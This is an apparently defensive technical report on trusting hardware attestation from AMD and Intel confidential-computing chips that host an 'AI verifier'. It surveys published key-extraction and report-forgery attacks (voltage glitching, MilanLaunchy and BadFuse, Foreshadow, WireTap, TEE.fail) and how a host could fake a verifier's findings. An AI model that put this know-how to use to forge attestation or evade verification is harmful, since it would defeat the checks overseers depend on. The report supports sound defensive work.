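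### How long vulnerable Intel machines stay trusted

Machines that were up to date the day before become outdated when a new level is introduced. Intel allows a grace period for updates, during which checkers can keep using the older list. Early versions of SGX had one grace period for everyone because a central Intel service checked all the quotes. Checkers now download the lists and check quotes themselves, so they can set their own grace periods.

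Van Schaik et al. (2022) examined in *SGX.Fail* how slow recovery affected two commercial products, the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX enclaves to keep transactions private, and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. A hardware flaw called ÆPIC Leak became public in August 2022, but Intel's service kept accepting vulnerable machines for months. The researchers used the flaw to extract the Secret Network's master key, which could decrypt all its private transactions. They concluded that neither vendor could meet its security goals, and thought the likely reasons were Intel's long update schedule and the manual work of updating.

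Intel has since made the new lists available on the day it publishes a flaw, but only to checkers that set "update" to "early" in their request. Other checkers get the older list. In August 2023, Intel put the delay for those checkers at about six to eight weeks. The delay is now 12 months.

| Recovery event | New levels with "early" | New levels by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
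| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

Event 21 covers two advisories about memory errors in TDX. Hosts fix the errors by updating the TDX module. In early December 2026, almost 300 days after the event, a checker using the default still doesn't require this update. Trust Authority applies new levels immediately, so two checkers that both rely on Intel can reach different conclusions about the same machine on the same day.

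A year is far too long for the AI verifier. The host would have 12 months to exploit a publicly described flaw while the verifier's software still reported the machine as up to date. The verifier should set "update" to "early", or request a specific event by its number, which Intel's service also allows. If the agreement fixes the number, both parties know which list applies, but someone has to change it after each event.

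The checker should also download the list itself. Intel signs each list and gives it an expiry date, commonly 30 days ahead, so a host that supplies the list could choose an older, unexpired one in which its firmware still counts as current. Intel's software also has an option to accept expired lists, for companies that want longer grace periods. A checker can detect an old list by reading the event number inside it, which Intel's signature covers.

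Grace periods can also give machines unequal time to update. One of Intel's sample rules accepts an outdated machine for seven months, counted from the date of the machine's own TCB level. A machine whose level dates from August 12, 2025 would pass until March 12, 2026, so it would have had 30 days to update when event 21 came on February 10, 2026. It would have had about six months if the event had come in September 2025, and no time if it had come in April 2026. A rule that counts from the day Intel publishes the new level gives every host the same amount of time.

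### What patches can't repair

TCB recovery depends on the chip having a secret that the attacker doesn't have. If a chip's root seed leaks, the attacker can compute its key for any firmware version, so raising the minimum version doesn't help. New firmware doesn't help either, because the chip will derive its future keys from the same seed. The checker's only remedy is to refuse the chip. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan chips using software alone.

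Shen and Qin's attack began with a flaw in the unchangeable boot ROM, which AMD had disclosed in 2021. A Milan chip can't stop a host from reinstalling the old firmware that exposes this flaw. AMD instead stopped shipping the kind of firmware that the attack needs and raised the bootloader's version number, so that an attacker who went back to the old firmware would receive only the old version's seed. Shen and Qin consider this fix cryptographically sound, and it would have contained the damage if they hadn't found a second flaw that led from the old firmware to the root seed.

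Memory encryption is also built into the silicon. On AMD's processors, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore see when a value repeats, and may be able to work out secrets from the pattern. Newer AMD processors can hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop a memory interposer, which reads the data from the connection outside the processor.

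AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about an attack in which researchers used access to the motherboard to make two memory addresses refer to the same memory location. Without a fix, the checker has no new version number to require. A machine with an interposer attached can run the newest version of every component, and its report will show those versions.

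## How to judge an AMD signing key

Raising the minimum firmware version restores trust only while the chip's root seed stays secret, and a report can't show whether the seed has leaked. The checker has to judge the key from other evidence: which processors researchers have extracted keys from, what they needed to do it, and whether newer firmware would have stopped them.

AMD's server processor generations are Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin, which use Zen 1 through Zen 5 cores in that order. SEV-SNP began with Milan. Researchers published extractions of signing keys in 2019, 2021 and 2026, all from Naples, Rome or Milan processors.

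### The fixed key on Naples

In 2019, AMD's chips still signed their reports with the unchanging Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) described firmware bugs in the secure processor on Naples chips that let them load their own SEV firmware and use it to copy the CEK. An attacker with the key could falsely claim that SEV was protecting a virtual machine. The custom firmware could also ignore a virtual machine's ban on debugging, which let the host decrypt its memory.

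Fixing the bugs didn't protect the CEK, because a host could go back to the old firmware and copy the key, and AMD had no way to revoke it. AMD's long-term fix was the VCEK.

Naples and Rome don't support SEV-SNP, so a checker that accepts only SEV-SNP reports excludes them. Milan and later chips still contain a CEK because they can also run SEV and SEV-ES virtual machines. The checker should therefore refuse SEV and SEV-ES reports from these chips too.

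### Voltage glitching on Naples, Rome and Milan

The 2019 attack depended on bugs that only Naples had. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues looked for an attack that needed no firmware bug.

The attack targeted the secure processor's first check. When the machine starts, the boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the motherboard, computes its hash and compares it with a hash stored in the ROM. It then uses the key to verify the signature on the next piece of firmware. If the comparison went wrong at the right moment, the ROM would accept somebody else's key, and then any firmware signed with it.

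If a processor's supply voltage drops for an instant, it may skip an instruction or get a wrong result. Causing this on purpose is called voltage glitching. On a server motherboard, a separate regulator powers the secure processor and adjusts the voltage on command. The researchers attached a small programmable controller that sent its own commands to the regulator, briefly lowering the voltage during the key check. If the check still rejected their key, the controller restarted the machine and tried again.

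The controller cost about $30, and the device for rewriting the motherboard's memory chip about $12. Both are ordinary hobbyist equipment, and the controller is small enough to stay inside a server's case. Finding the right settings took less than six hours for each processor. The table shows the results with the final settings. Its last column is calculated from the success rate and the 3.14 seconds each attempt took.

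| Processor tested | Generation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate | Expected wait for one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Naples | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| EPYC 7272 | Rome | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| EPYC 72F3 | Milan | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

Buhren and colleagues report average waits for a success of 13.5 minutes on Naples and 46.5 minutes on Milan. The Naples figure doesn't match the success rate, but they warn that successes came unevenly over time, and six successes are too few for a precise estimate. These details matter little to a checker, because an attacker needs to succeed only once to get the key and can leave the controller running overnight.

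### Why firmware version 255 gives away the root seed

On Milan, the hash chain should have limited the damage to keys for old firmware. But the boot ROM reads the version number from the firmware's own header, and only the firmware's signature guarantees that the number is correct. Once the glitch had made the ROM accept their key, the researchers could write any number in the header and sign it, and they chose 255, the highest possible. The ROM hashes the root seed 255 − v times for version v, so for version 255 it doesn't hash it at all. In the toy chain of the previous section, this is like declaring version 5 and starting from 37.

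The real boot ROM doesn't pass on the root seed itself. It passes on two values computed from it:

start of the next component's chain = SHA-384(eight zero bytes, seed for version 255)

seed for version 254 = SHA-384(seed for version 255)

The firmware normally uses the second value when a host wants to report an older version. In this attack, the first value was enough to compute every key for bootloader version 255, and the second was enough for every key from version 254 down to 0. Together they could produce every key that the root seed could. AMD's real bootloader versions are far below 255, so the attacker can also compute the keys for firmware that AMD hasn't written yet.

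Buhren and colleagues derived the VCEKs of their Milan chip for all possible versions. Four counters of 256 values each give more than four billion keys. As proof, they signed their paper's title with extracted keys, so that others could check the signatures against the public keys on AMD's servers.

The stricter design from the previous section would have prevented this. It makes the key depend on the firmware's contents, so the attacker's firmware would have received a key that AMD had never certified. Buhren and colleagues had already proposed this design in 2021.

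### What the glitch means for a checker

One way a host could use the glitch is to install altered firmware on the machine that runs the AI verifier. The report would still pass because the launch measurement covers the virtual machine and not the secure processor's firmware. When the researchers tried this on a Rome system with the latest SEV firmware available, they could use the debugging commands despite the virtual machine's policy.

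The host could also extract the keys from a different chip of the same generation and forge that chip's reports on an ordinary computer. It wouldn't need a complete working server. The researchers attacked their Milan chip on a motherboard that doesn't officially support it, because only the secure processor had to start. A seal on the server in the data centre wouldn't prevent this unless the checker accepted only that server's chip identifier.

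AMD and Buhren disagreed publicly about how serious this was. TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* reports that Buhren answered AMD by pointing to his team's earlier code, which used the keys of one AMD processor to read a protected virtual machine's memory in a data centre. The two positions are compatible. Extracting a chip's keys requires physical access to it, but an attacker can buy a chip, extract its keys and use them from anywhere.

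Buhren also said that the attack would work whether or not AMD updated its firmware. The glitch hits the boot ROM before any updatable firmware runs, so protection requires new silicon. Buhren and colleagues suggested circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, as smartcards have, and boot code that repeats its critical checks. They didn't expect any single measure to be enough. For example, if the voltage regulator were moved inside the processor, attackers could still cause faults with electromagnetic pulses.

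### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

After 2021, a cloud customer could still reason that stealing a VCEK required opening a machine, and that AMD had always excluded physical attacks from what SEV-SNP protects against. In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that a VCEK can be stolen on Milan without opening the machine. They combined MilanLaunchy, an attack that runs unauthorised code on the secure processor, with BadFuse, which uses that code to get the root seed.

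MilanLaunchy exploits a mistake in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covers the encrypted file, not the decrypted program, so someone who can change the decryption key can change the program without changing the signed file. AMD protected the decryption key with a separate check, but that check relies on a secret that is identical in every Milan chip. Anyone who gets the secret from one chip can pass the check on all of them.

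AMD disclosed this flaw in November 2021. The public record, CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), classifies it as insufficient verification of data authenticity. AMD gave no technical details, so Shen and Qin had to reconstruct the flaw by reverse-engineering the firmware.

They tested both attacks on EPYC 7413 processors in an ordinary server motherboard. They installed the altered start-up firmware through the board's management controller, a small computer that lets administrators service a machine remotely. Preparing the firmware took a few minutes of computation on average. Unlike glitching, the attack doesn't depend on repeated luck. The server also went on to start Linux normally, so they could read the results from its main memory without measuring equipment.

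On its own, MilanLaunchy yields only the keys for an outdated bootloader, and a checker that requires a sensible minimum version would reject them. BadFuse removes this limit. The root seed is stored in fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Shen and Qin confirmed that the chip blocks reads of the seed after start-up, but nothing stopped the separate circuit that writes fuses from writing to the ones that hold secrets. AMD's firmware includes a function that uses this circuit so that server manufacturers can tie a processor to their own start-up firmware.

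Shen and Qin found two ways to extract a chip's secrets by writing to its fuses. One uses an undocumented feature that lets a chip trust a firmware key other than AMD's if the fuses contain its hash. After writing the hash of their own key, they could sign firmware with version number 255, as in the 2021 attack but without needing a glitch. The other recovers the seed one bit at a time. Setting a bit to 1 changes the chip's VCEK only if the bit was 0, so the attacker can deduce all 256 bits by watching whether the key changes. AMD had designed an error check that would have made this much harder, but it was switched off.

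Both methods alter the chip permanently. The bit-by-bit method leaves every bit of the seed set to 1, so the chip can no longer produce signatures that match AMD's certificates. The attacker still can, because they know the original seed. An inspector who could test the chip directly might notice the change, but the checker sees only reports and cannot tell forged ones from genuine ones.

As in 2021, the attack lets someone sign a report for any firmware version. But now anyone with administrator access to the host and the ability to rewrite its start-up firmware can carry it out, and the host's operator has both by definition. Shen and Qin have also published working code for the whole attack.

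### AMD's reply

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | AMD discloses the firmware-decryption flaw |
| January 6, 2026 | Shen and Qin report MilanLaunchy to AMD |
| January 20 | AMD sets February 24 as the publication date |
| January 30 | AMD asks to postpone to May 12, because the attack also affects Threadripper PRO workstation processors |
| April 8 | Shen and Qin report BadFuse |
| April 29 | AMD replies that no action is necessary |
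| May 12 | AMD publishes a brief on MilanLaunchy |

AMD did not act on BadFuse because the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD called the combination a "chain attack". AMD's brief of May 12, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on start-up firmware from package MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

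The facts in AMD's reply are correct, but they don't support its conclusion, because the host chooses which firmware to install. Milan's boot ROM still accepts the old bootloader, so a host can reinstall it, extract the seed, and from then on sign reports that claim the newest version. AMD relies on its 2021 fix to dismiss BadFuse, but that fix never prevented a host from going back to old firmware. It only made going back pointless by limiting the attacker to outdated keys, and BadFuse removes that limit.

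The fact that the attack takes several steps is no reassurance either. AMD tied the key to the firmware version to protect reports from a host that has already broken into old firmware, so the design was meant to withstand attacks that start from a known flaw in old firmware.

AMD could have made the better argument that the flaw is in silicon it has already sold, and that a firmware update can't stop a host that is willing to remove the update. "No action" may accurately describe what AMD's firmware engineers could do, but it doesn't excuse leaving checkers uninformed. The May 12 brief doesn't mention BadFuse, and a checker who relied on it would conclude that a Milan report with a recent version number is sound. The brief also links MilanLaunchy to three numbered flaws, two of them with 2024 identifiers, without explaining how a 2021 fix addressed them.

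AMD took a different approach in August, when it announced fixes for another attack that Shen had reported. That attack needs physical access, which AMD doesn't promise to protect against, but AMD fixed it as an extra precaution. BadFuse is a software attack by a malicious host, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. The most likely explanation for the difference is that new firmware could fix the physical attack but not BadFuse. The fixes announced in August don't seem to be a response to BadFuse, since AMD released the one for Milan on December 2, 2025, four months before it heard of BadFuse.

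### What nobody has tested on Genoa and Turin

Genoa and Turin probably aren't vulnerable to MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin compared firmware from several generations and found that the signed header on these two also contains a hash of the decrypted program. If an attacker changes the decryption key, the program no longer matches its hash, and the secure processor rejects it. Shen and Qin did not test this by attacking the chips.

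Shen and Qin don't report testing BadFuse on Genoa or Turin. This matters because MilanLaunchy is only one way of getting code onto the secure processor. On Milan, they couldn't tell whether AMD had forgotten to write-protect the fuses or had built a protection and left it off, and either mistake could have carried over to later chips. If it did, any flaw that lets a host run code on the secure processor, even one AMD has since fixed, might expose the root seed, provided the chip still accepts the flawed firmware.

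Researchers have found such flaws on these generations. The one AMD disclosed in May affects Genoa, its smaller relative Siena, and Turin, and AMD says it may allow code to run on the secure processor. The ETH Zurich group that discovered Fabricked reported this flaw in September 2025. The group's project page, XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), describes a software-only attack that succeeded every time on an EPYC 9334 (Genoa) and an EPYC 9135 (Turin). The attack gave the host the same access to the chip's internal settings that the secure processor has. The researchers used this access to forge reports and turn on debugging, but they don't report extracting a key. A later attack by the same project, XCA's *Mior* (2026), also forges reports without stealing the key, by misdirecting the secure processor's memory traffic.

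Someone who controls an old bootloader can get the signing keys for all newer SNP firmware, so it matters which version number a fix raises. In its May bulletin, AMD asked for bootloader version 12 on Genoa, which keeps the new keys from anyone who controlled an older bootloader. On Turin, it asked for version 2 of the secure processor's operating system. A checker should require at least these versions.

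The physical-access attack that AMD announced in August affects Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors between November 10 and December 15, 2025. Its announcement covers running code on the secure processor but doesn't mention keys, so it is unclear whether an attacker could also have obtained the seed.

More flaws of this kind are likely. According to Shen and Qin, a review by AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities in the secure processor's firmware before SEV-SNP came out. After AMD published part of the source code in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, some caused by typos. The abstract of a conference talk, C3VOC's *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, describes a takeover of an AMD secure processor that began as a glitching project but succeeded through software bugs. The abstract doesn't name the chip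 or mention attestation keys, so it is little evidence against any particular server processor.

Voltage glitching also seems to be publicly untested on Genoa and Turin. The method doesn't depend on a bug, and it worked on three generations in a row. AMD may have added defences since then, but without a published attempt there is no way to know how well they work.

Nobody has published a key from Genoa, which has been on sale since late 2022, and that is some evidence in its favor. Milan's keys were public within a year of its release. For a cloud customer, four years without a published extraction is reasonable grounds for trusting Genoa. It is much weaker evidence for the AI verifier, because the host may have a state's laboratories and no interest in publishing what they find.

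### Which signatures to accept

| Generation | Published key extractions | Does newer firmware help? | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | 2019 through firmware bugs, 2021 by glitching | No | Refuse |
| Rome | 2021 by glitching | No | Refuse |
| Milan | 2021 by glitching, 2026 by software alone | No | Refuse if the host is under suspicion |
| Genoa, Siena | None known | Yes, unless the root seed has leaked | Accept only with current minimum versions and evidence about the machine |
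| Turin | None known | Yes, unless the root seed has leaked | The same as for Genoa |

To refuse Milan, a checker only has to remove Milan's root key from the ones it trusts, because AMD has a separate root key for each product line. A forger with a Milan seed could write in the report that the processor was a Genoa, but AMD's certificate for the signing key would still lead back to the Milan root.

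Some cloud customers will want to keep their Milan machines, because they trust their provider and mostly want protection against outsiders. They need to accept reports only from the provider's own chips, because otherwise anyone who buys one Milan processor can extract its seed and pose as the customer's virtual machine.

Using the VLEK, the signing key that AMD issues to cloud companies, doesn't avoid the problem. AMD encrypts the VLEK for delivery to a particular chip, and Shen and Qin point out that its security depends on that chip's VCEK. Someone with the chip's root seed could presumably decrypt it, though nobody seems to have demonstrated this. A stolen VLEK would be worse for the checker than a stolen VCEK, because VLEK certificates don't identify the chip, so a list of accepted chips wouldn't help.

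The chip's past matters as much as its present condition, because the root seed never changes. A previous owner could have extracted the seed years before the host bought the server. The host could also have extracted it before the agreement began, then installed the latest firmware and invited inspectors in. This is a particular problem when the checker has already accepted findings from an AI verifier on a Milan machine. Rerunning the verifier on the same chip with newer firmware wouldn't remove the doubt about those findings, so the checker would have to ask for a run on a different generation of processor.

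## How to judge an Intel signing key

A checker who distrusts AMD's Milan processors can ask for a newer AMD processor. Asking for a newer Intel processor doesn't help, because the published method of stealing a signing key works on every generation of Intel server processor that supports TDX. Intel's signing enclaves keep their data in the machine's ordinary memory modules, where only encryption protects it. Researchers have bypassed Intel's protection with software attacks, which Intel could block, and with equipment attached to the memory, which it can't.

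### Foreshadow, a leak that patches could fix

In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted the keys of Intel's own enclaves using only software. Processors save time by running some instructions before checking whether the program may use the data. If the check fails, the processor throws the results away, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses. SGX encrypted an enclave's data in main memory but not in the innermost cache, so the researchers could read its secrets there. The attack worked even if the enclave had no bugs and wasn't running.

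At the time, the quoting enclave kept its attestation key in an encrypted file on disk. The researchers stole the key to that file, decrypted it, and used the attestation key to sign quotes for code that they fully controlled outside SGX. Intel's own attestation service approved the quotes. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that Intel had designed the service to hide which machine had signed a quote, to protect the owner's privacy. One stolen key could therefore be used to sign quotes for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it. Quotes now contain a certificate for a particular processor's PCK, so a checker can at least tell chips apart.

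Two teams found Foreshadow independently, and the first told Intel on January 3, 2018. The public learned of it in August, when Intel described the repair. New microcode cleared enclave data from the cache and came with a higher security version number, which gave every patched machine new sealing and attestation keys. A checker could then refuse stolen keys because they belonged to an outdated version. The repair worked because Foreshadow exposed keys that enclaves had already derived, but not the processor secret they derive them from, which software can't read.

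Even after the patch, a program sharing the processor core through hyper-threading might still catch enclave data before the processor cleared it. Intel therefore made its attestation show whether hyper-threading was on and left the checker to decide whether to accept that. The patch also could not show whether a machine had been attacked earlier. The researchers thought an owner was unlikely to notice a Foreshadow attack, and CERT/CC (2018), a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, advised users to consider replacing their SGX keys in case an attacker already had them.

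Software leaks of this kind recurred, but each time TCB recovery was available as a remedy. In 2020, after the SGAxe attack, Intel announced another TCB recovery to invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed, according to The Hacker News (2020).

### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that leave Intel without that remedy. Both use a passive memory interposer, which records the encrypted traffic without changing it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports how long each attack took.

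| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 30, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | 3rd generation Xeon | 4th and 5th generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Intel technology broken | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time to get a signing key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The list of processors comes from *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement about the attack. The researchers themselves report working on a 5th generation Xeon. SC Media also gives 45 minutes for WireTap. The 15 minutes for TEE.fail is less certain because it comes only from the essay, but the exact figure matters little when the host can keep the machine open all night.

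The price matters more, because many users of TEEs had dismissed physical attacks as practical only for well-funded laboratories. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched a processor's memory traffic to learn which addresses an enclave used. Later work took from them a cost of about $170,000 for such a setup. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls that figure vastly overestimated. They built their setup from second-hand equipment with hobbyists' tools.

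They also needed control of the machine's operating system, partly because their equipment can monitor only one memory channel and a TDX server has at least sixteen. An intruder in a data centre would have to arrange both physical access and control of the operating system, but the host of an AI verifier already has both.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives away a key

The interposer never learns the memory encryption key, and it doesn't need to. Intel's servers encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, which works on 16 bytes at a time:

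ciphertext = AES(data XOR mask) XOR mask

XOR combines two strings of bits, and AES is a standard cipher that uses a secret key. The processor computes the mask from another secret key and the memory address, so the same data stored at two addresses gives different ciphertext. But the mask for one address never changes while the machine is running. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that a value written twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext both times, as on AMD's processors.

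An observer can therefore build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. If a memory location can hold only a few possible values, each has its own fixed ciphertext there, and an observer who has learned which is which can read the location as if it were unencrypted. A long random secret isn't directly exposed, because it has too many possible values to list. It becomes vulnerable when a program handles it in small pieces, as signing programs do.

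Intel's PCK is a key for a signature method called ECDSA. Each time the program signs a file, it picks a new random number k, which must stay secret, and computes two numbers, r and s, that together form the signature. They satisfy this equation, in which h is the hash of the file, d is the private key, and n is a large public number:

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

"Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Anyone can see h, r, s and n. An outsider can't solve the equation for d while k is also unknown, but anyone who learns k can.

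To compute r, the program has to perform a long calculation with k, and to save time it works through k a few bits at a time. It first prepares a table with one entry for each possible piece, then copies the entry it needs to a working location. Suppose the pieces are two bits long and an observer has worked out the ciphertext of each entry:

| Piece of k | Ciphertext that appears |
|---|---|
| 00 | 9F |
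| 01 | 3C |
| 10 | E1 |
| 11 | 58 |

During one signature the observer sees E1, 3C and 58. These correspond to the pieces 10, 01 and 11, so k is 100111 in binary, or 39. Suppose that n is 101 and that for this signature h = 20, r = 5 and s = 15. Then s × k is 585, which leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 101. Subtracting h gives 60, and dividing by r gives the private key, 12.

Real keys have 256 bits, but the method is the same, and it explains why Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation. It also explains why careful programming didn't help. Cryptographic programmers write "constant-time" code, which takes the same time and touches the same addresses whatever the secret is. This hides which table entry the program uses from someone who sees only times and addresses, but it doesn't hide the value the program then writes to memory.

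Intel's earlier encryption would have prevented this. On ordinary PC processors, SGX changed the mask on every write, so the same value never produced a recognisable ciphertext. In 2019, Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that enclaves withstood probes on the memory connection, and a checker who learned about SGX from work of that period may still believe this. Intel gave up the protection when it moved SGX to servers, where it wanted to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption in existing processors, so a fix requires new ones.

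### One stolen PCK is enough for SGX and TDX

Intel's SGX protects enclaves and TDX protects virtual machines, but the same provisioning certification enclave certifies the keys that sign quotes for both. Chuang and colleagues took the PCK from this enclave. With it they could create their own attestation key on any computer, certify it as if it had come from Intel's quoting enclave, and sign either kind of quote. A flaw in how the server protects an SGX enclave therefore breaks attestation for TDX too, however well TDX protects its virtual machines.

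According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the team forged a TDX quote with a nonsensical measurement, and Intel's checking software gave it UpToDate, the highest status. Nobody can write software that hashes to a value chosen for its pattern, so the team used the nonsensical value to prove that no machine had measured anything.

The checking software correctly gave the quote a high status, because the status describes the processor's firmware and the stolen PCK came from a fully patched machine with a certificate to show it. The checker has to determine separately whether the measurement belongs to the agreed software, by comparing it with the expected value. That comparison would have led the checker to refuse this particular quote, but a host that wanted to deceive the checker would have filled in the expected value.

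Part of the status depends on the version of the TDX module, which a forger with a stolen PCK can falsify because it comes from the quote, and the forger writes the quote. The versions of the microcode and other low-level components come from the PCK's certificate, which the forger can't alter. If Intel fixes a flaw in the TDX module and raises its version number, the forger can fill in the new number.

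The researchers tried their forgeries on real products. Users of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, rely on TDX to stop operators from cheating them. On a test copy, they showed that an operator could take BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without anyone noticing. The researchers also ran AI workloads without any TEE and passed Nvidia's checks by using a report from a graphics processor in another computer. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. This offers little reassurance, because a well-made forgery looks like an ordinary quote.

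### What the researchers took from AMD's Zen 5

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked an AMD processor with Zen 5 cores and extracted signing keys from software that was using the OpenSSL cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. They didn't extract the VCEK, so they didn't break AMD's attestation in the way they broke Intel's, although summaries often give that impression. Shen and Qin, who extracted AMD's keys on Milan by another method, describe the two TEE.fail results separately, as extraction of the complete PCK on Intel and a renewed leak of information from encrypted memory on AMD.

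The difference is probably because AMD's secure processor signs inside the chip, where the interposer can't observe it. The virtual machine's own data does pass through the memory modules. Ciphertext hiding, AMD's feature for keeping encrypted data from the hypervisor, was on during the attack and made no difference.

For the AI verifier, the consequence depends on how it ties its findings to a report. If it puts a hash of each finding in the report's 64 free bytes, stealing keys from the virtual machine doesn't let the host change the finding. To avoid requesting a new report each time, a designer might instead have the verifier create a signing key when it starts, put a hash of the public key in one report, and sign all later findings with the private key. A host with an interposer could then steal the private key and sign any findings it liked, and the checker would trace them back to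 a genuine report.

On Intel, the researchers also took a secret directly from an application. They extracted a private key from an enclave of the Secret Network, the privacy blockchain mentioned earlier, and used it to obtain the network's master key without using the PCK. Even if Intel rewrote its own enclaves to stop the leaks, other software on the machine would still be exposed. According to The Hacker News, Chuang and colleagues recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive.

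### What the vendors exclude

AMD and Intel responded on October 28, 2025. AMD's bulletin, AMD-SB-3040, refers to a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP that lists which attacks the product is meant to stop. Intel said the new research didn't change its earlier statement about WireTap and Battering RAM (which uses an interposer to alter memory traffic) that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to the Ritual engineer, Intel also didn't give the flaw a number in the public register of vulnerabilities.

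Chuang and colleagues don't dispute that the vendors said so beforehand. They object that server TEEs rely on the data centre operator to keep intruders away from the hardware, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join who can present a valid quote, wherever the machine is, so the person the TEE is supposed to guard against may have it at home.

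*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (June 2025) made this point before anyone demonstrated the attack. It argued that vendors should extend their promises to cover physical access, because customers implicitly trust the cloud company, but nothing in a report shows which company, if any, runs the machine.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer. The Ritual engineer, who is otherwise critical of how people use TEEs, points out that a stranger can't walk into a large cloud company's data centre and attach equipment to a server. Even an insider would need help from several people, any of whom might talk. An AI verifier on the host's own machine has none of this protection, and if the host is a state, its guards and technicians may be bound to secrecy. Intel says its product doesn't protect against physical attacks, so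 the checker shouldn't rely on it to do so.

### Judging a particular PCK

Since no firmware fixes the leak, the checker needs to know who has had physical access to the chip, and when. The date matters because the PCK changes when Intel raises the version numbers it depends on. This gives Intel's design one advantage over a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked. If a previous owner copied the PCK and then sold the processor, the new owner can install a microcode update with a higher version number, which gives the processor a new PCK that the previous owner doesn't know. The old PCK still works for forgeries until the checker refuses the old version, which can take an extra 12 months if the checker uses Intel's default list.

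An update that concerns only the TDX module doesn't retire a stolen PCK. Intel's recovery event of February 2026 was such an update, so on its own it didn't retire a PCK stolen in 2025.

No update stops a host that still has the machine. The host can install the new firmware, reattach the interposer, and extract the new PCK in about 15 minutes. TCB recovery worked after Foreshadow because the patch also closed the leak, but here it only replaces one exposed key with another.

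Buyers of used hardware have begun to ask about this. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could steal a PCK months or years before a processor goes into service, and asks whether a fresh key, a physical audit and a locked enclosure would together restore trust. Nobody had answered when the page was last saved. The audit and the lock would have to cover the whole period since the current PCK was created, because the host may already have the key if the lock is fitted later.

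Revocation helps only with keys that Intel knows about, and a host that steals a key to cheat on an agreement won't put it online. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation list to block quotes from a demonstration that used a genuine key, but the TEE.fail researchers had put that demonstration online.

The worst leak would be of the secret from which a processor derives all its PCKs, since Intel can't replace that secret. This has happened, though apparently not on a server processor that would run an AI verifier. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies read the root provisioning key out of an Intel processor. heise online considered the practical significance small. On March 31, 2026, a researcher from the same company announced that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Gemini Lake, a family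 of cheap Pentium and Celeron processors for PCs. Those processors use this key to decrypt their individual SGX keys.

Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines without the latest fixes or the recommended write protection, and had used flaws that Intel had addressed as early as 2017. It said the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. It planned to have its attestation service point to the relevant advisory for these processors. The checker can refuse them without losing anything, since nobody would choose them to run a large AI model.

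A checker can't pick a safe Xeon generation or firmware version. If the host is under suspicion, the checker should accept a valid quote from any Xeon only with separate evidence that nobody could have attached equipment to that processor's memory since it received its current PCK. Nobody has published a signing key taken from AMD's Genoa or Turin, but that isn't enough reason to choose AMD, since an attacker who can't steal the key may still be able to make the secure processor sign something false.

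## How a genuine key can be made to sign a false report

A processor measures a confidential virtual machine when the machine starts, but the software inside may not request a signed report until hours later. Meanwhile, both AMD and Intel processors keep the measurement in the server's ordinary memory modules. A host that can change the stored measurement doesn't need the signing key. It can start an altered AI verifier, replace its measurement with that of the agreed verifier, and let the processor sign the false report.

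Such a report passes every check. The altered verifier is running on the machine, so it can request the report and put the checker's random value and a false finding in the 64 free bytes. The chip identifier is correct, and the signature comes from the chip's real key.

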